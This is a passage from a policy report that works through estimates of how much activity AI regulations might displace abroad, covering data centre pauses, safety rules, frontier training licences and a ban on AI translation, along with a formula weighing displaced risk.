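OECD's *What to expect from the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism* finds that the EU's carbon charge on imports protects European steelmakers but raises costs for European manufacturers that buy steel. The charge covers only about 3% of EU imports. A law that covered AI models but not services made with them would leave a similar gap, because a foreign accounting firm could use a banned model and export only the finished accounts.

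### Four worked estimates

Nobody has measured displacement from any of the four AI limits in this table. The figures are the report's own estimates, and a reader who disagrees with an assumption can replace it.

| Limit | Activity counted | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year state pause on data centres | Construction during the pause | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| National safety rule on AI products sold there | Unsafe use of AI | −50% | 0% | 10% |
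| National licence for frontier training | Training of frontier models | −12% | 25% | 85% |
| The same licence, plus a ban on selling unlicensed models | Training of frontier models | −16% | 5% | 37% |
| Ban on AI in translation | Translation done with AI | 17% | 60% | 90% |

#### A one-year state pause on data centres

A state that stops issuing data centre permits might block 1,000 MW that developers would otherwise have started building this year. The number of grid requests would be a poor starting point for estimating that amount, because many requests come to nothing. In New York, more than 8,000 MW of requests joined the queue in 2025 alone (Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*, 2026), but the state has few large data centres (Izaguirre, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*, 2026).

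| What happens to the 1,000 MW | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build elsewhere | 200 MW | 550 MW | 800 MW |
| Developers wait and build in the state later | 600 MW | 300 MW | 100 MW |
| Nobody builds it | 200 MW | 150 MW | 100 MW |
| Displacement rate during the pause | 20% | 55% | 80% |
| Displacement rate after the waiting projects return | 50% | 79% | 89% |

The rate rises after the pause because the state recovers the projects that waited. In the central case, its loss falls from 1,000 MW to 700 MW, so the rate becomes 550 ÷ 700, or 79%. A higher rate therefore doesn't mean the state has lost more.

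Expected displacement depends mainly on what one assumes about how quickly developers can start elsewhere. By the Carnegie estimates, delaying a 100 MW project costs about $550 million for a year and $178 million for three months. A developer facing a year's delay would gain by moving to a second site that adds only three months, unless abandoning the first site and using the second would cost more than the $372 million difference. If moving meant two years in another queue, the developer would do better to wait.

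The central figure is close to the rough guess of one half for Singapore's halt. The Danish result and the ease of moving between states could also justify a higher figure. Critics of Maine's proposed pause predicted that projects would go to neighbouring states, according to JURIST's *Maine passes first moratorium on large data centers in US* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that no other state had a statewide pause in force when New York acted in July. If several neighbouring states adopted one, the low case would become more likely.

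#### A national safety rule on AI products sold there

Suppose a country requires safety testing for every AI product sold there, and this adds 2% to its own developers' costs. Because the rule applies wherever a product is developed, developers gain by leaving only if they can do without customers in that country. If the rule instead covered only products developed in the country, film production gives a range for how much development would move.

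| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Activity that moves per point of cost | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Development that would move under a territorial rule | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Share that can do without home customers | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| Development that moves | 0.05% | 0.6% | 4.4% |

The high case does not distinguish between the two kinds of limit. It may be realistic for young companies, because European startups lost American investment worth about 5% of their funding after the GDPR. The central case looks more plausible for established developers.

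The rule is meant to reduce unsafe use, so its displacement rate should count unsafe use rather than development. Suppose it cuts unsafe use at home by 100 units. If developers change their products only in that country, the rate is zero. If they build the safeguards into every version and this removes 50 units abroad, the rate is −50%. If founders who left create unsafe products for other markets and add 10 units, the rate is 10%. The result therefore depends mainly on whether developers find it cheaper to have one version of a product or two.

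Some market-based rules may attract activity, as strict data-transfer laws seem to have attracted data centres to consumer-facing economies. Safety-testing requirements are unlikely to have this effect unless the testing has to take place in the country.

#### A national licence for frontier training

Suppose a government requires a licence to train any frontier model, and refusals and delays cut domestic training by 100 units. Some of that training may reappear abroad because the country's own developers rent computers there, and some because foreign rivals expand.

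| For every 100 units lost at home | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The country's developers train abroad | +5 | +25 | +60 |
| Foreign rivals change their own training | −17 | 0 | +25 |
| Displacement rate | −12% | 25% | 85% |

The row for rivals borrows the range from the example of a 12-month American pause, which was an illustration, not a measurement.

The figures for training abroad are judgements. The low figure would fit the United States if the government refused to license chip exports to anyone trying to avoid the rule. The high figure would fit a country without control over chips, or one whose developers already had plenty of computing capacity abroad.

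A government could also ban the sale of models that developers trained without a licence. If the ban prevented four fifths of the training that domestic developers would otherwise do abroad, the first row would fall to 1, 5 and 12 units, and the rates to −16%, 5% and 37%. The remaining fifth allows for developers that use a model only internally or give up the home market. The ban would have little effect on rivals that never sold in the home market, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from how rivals respond.

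#### A ban on AI in a traded office service

In the translation example, a domestic agency without AI charges $1,000 and a foreign agency with AI costs $600, including checks. Staying with the domestic agency therefore costs about 67% more. Multiplying that 67% by the film range predicts that 17 to 147% of orders would move abroad. No more than 100% can move, so the film estimates don't work for a price gap this large.

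A better estimate starts with the share of orders that buyers could place with a foreign supplier. Suppose 70% of orders could go abroad, with the rest too confidential or too specialised, and 85% of the orders that could go abroad do. Then about 60% of all orders leave (0.70 × 0.85). If both figures are 95%, about 90% leave. The low case is 17%, the bottom of the film range, for buyers who are very loyal or slow to change.

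As before, the share of orders that leaves is also the displacement rate for AI translation. These figures assume that the government cannot stop imports made with AI. If its auditors could reliably detect such imports, most of the displacement would disappear.

### When displacement defeats the purpose

Whether a displacement rate of 55% is a failure depends on what the government wanted. A rule meant to protect local consumers from an unsafe product can succeed whether the product's maker complies, withdraws it or moves abroad, as long as residents can't easily get around the rule. A data centre pause can protect a state's water even if every project goes to a neighbouring state, unless that state draws on the same river. But a ban meant to save translators' jobs can fail if most translation orders go elsewhere.

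A US rule on lead pollution shows how a limit can succeed locally while causing harm elsewhere. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2021), in *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation*, studied a stricter US standard for lead in the air, adopted in 2009, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. Lead levels near those plants fell sharply. But American companies exported more used batteries to Mexico, where the recycling industry expanded rapidly and more babies near recycling plants there had low birth weights, according to NBER's *Tighter US Lead Pollution Standards Shifted Industry to Mexico* (2021).

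For a danger that can cross borders, such as the theft of a powerful model, what matters is the risk of the activity that moves:

share of benefit cancelled = displacement rate × (risk per unit elsewhere ÷ risk per unit at home)

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever a factory emits it, so the risk ratio is 1 and a leakage rate of 30% cancels 30% of the benefit. For AI training, the risk ratio can differ from 1 because safeguards vary from place to place.

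Suppose a licensing requirement reduces frontier training at home by 100 runs, and 30 of them reappear abroad. Twenty go to a country with equally good security, and ten go to a country where thieves are four times as likely to steal the model. If each run at home carried one unit of risk, the requirement removes 100 units at home but adds (20 × 1) + (10 × 4), or 60 units, abroad. Displacement has therefore cancelled 60% of the benefit, even though the displacement rate is 30%.

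Dividing 1 by the displacement rate gives how many times riskier the activity must be abroad than at home before a limit stops reducing total risk. For a training licence, the central displacement estimate is 25%, so activity abroad would have to be four times as risky. At the high estimate of 85%, it would have to be only about 1.2 times as risky. For the sales ban, the central estimate is 5%, so it would have to be 20 times as risky.

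A government can also lower the risk ratio. In the example, if it persuaded the less secure country to adopt the same protections, the 30 runs that moved would cancel 30% of the benefit instead of 60%. Persuading that country may be easier than preventing the runs from moving, especially if only a few countries have enough chips to host them.

The formula assumes that total risk rises steadily with the amount of activity. This is reasonable for thefts or accidents that become more likely with each run. It works badly if a single powerful enough model could cause a catastrophe, because stopping 99 of 100 developers may do little more than delay that model. The value of the delay depends on how much safer anyone could make the model in the meantime.
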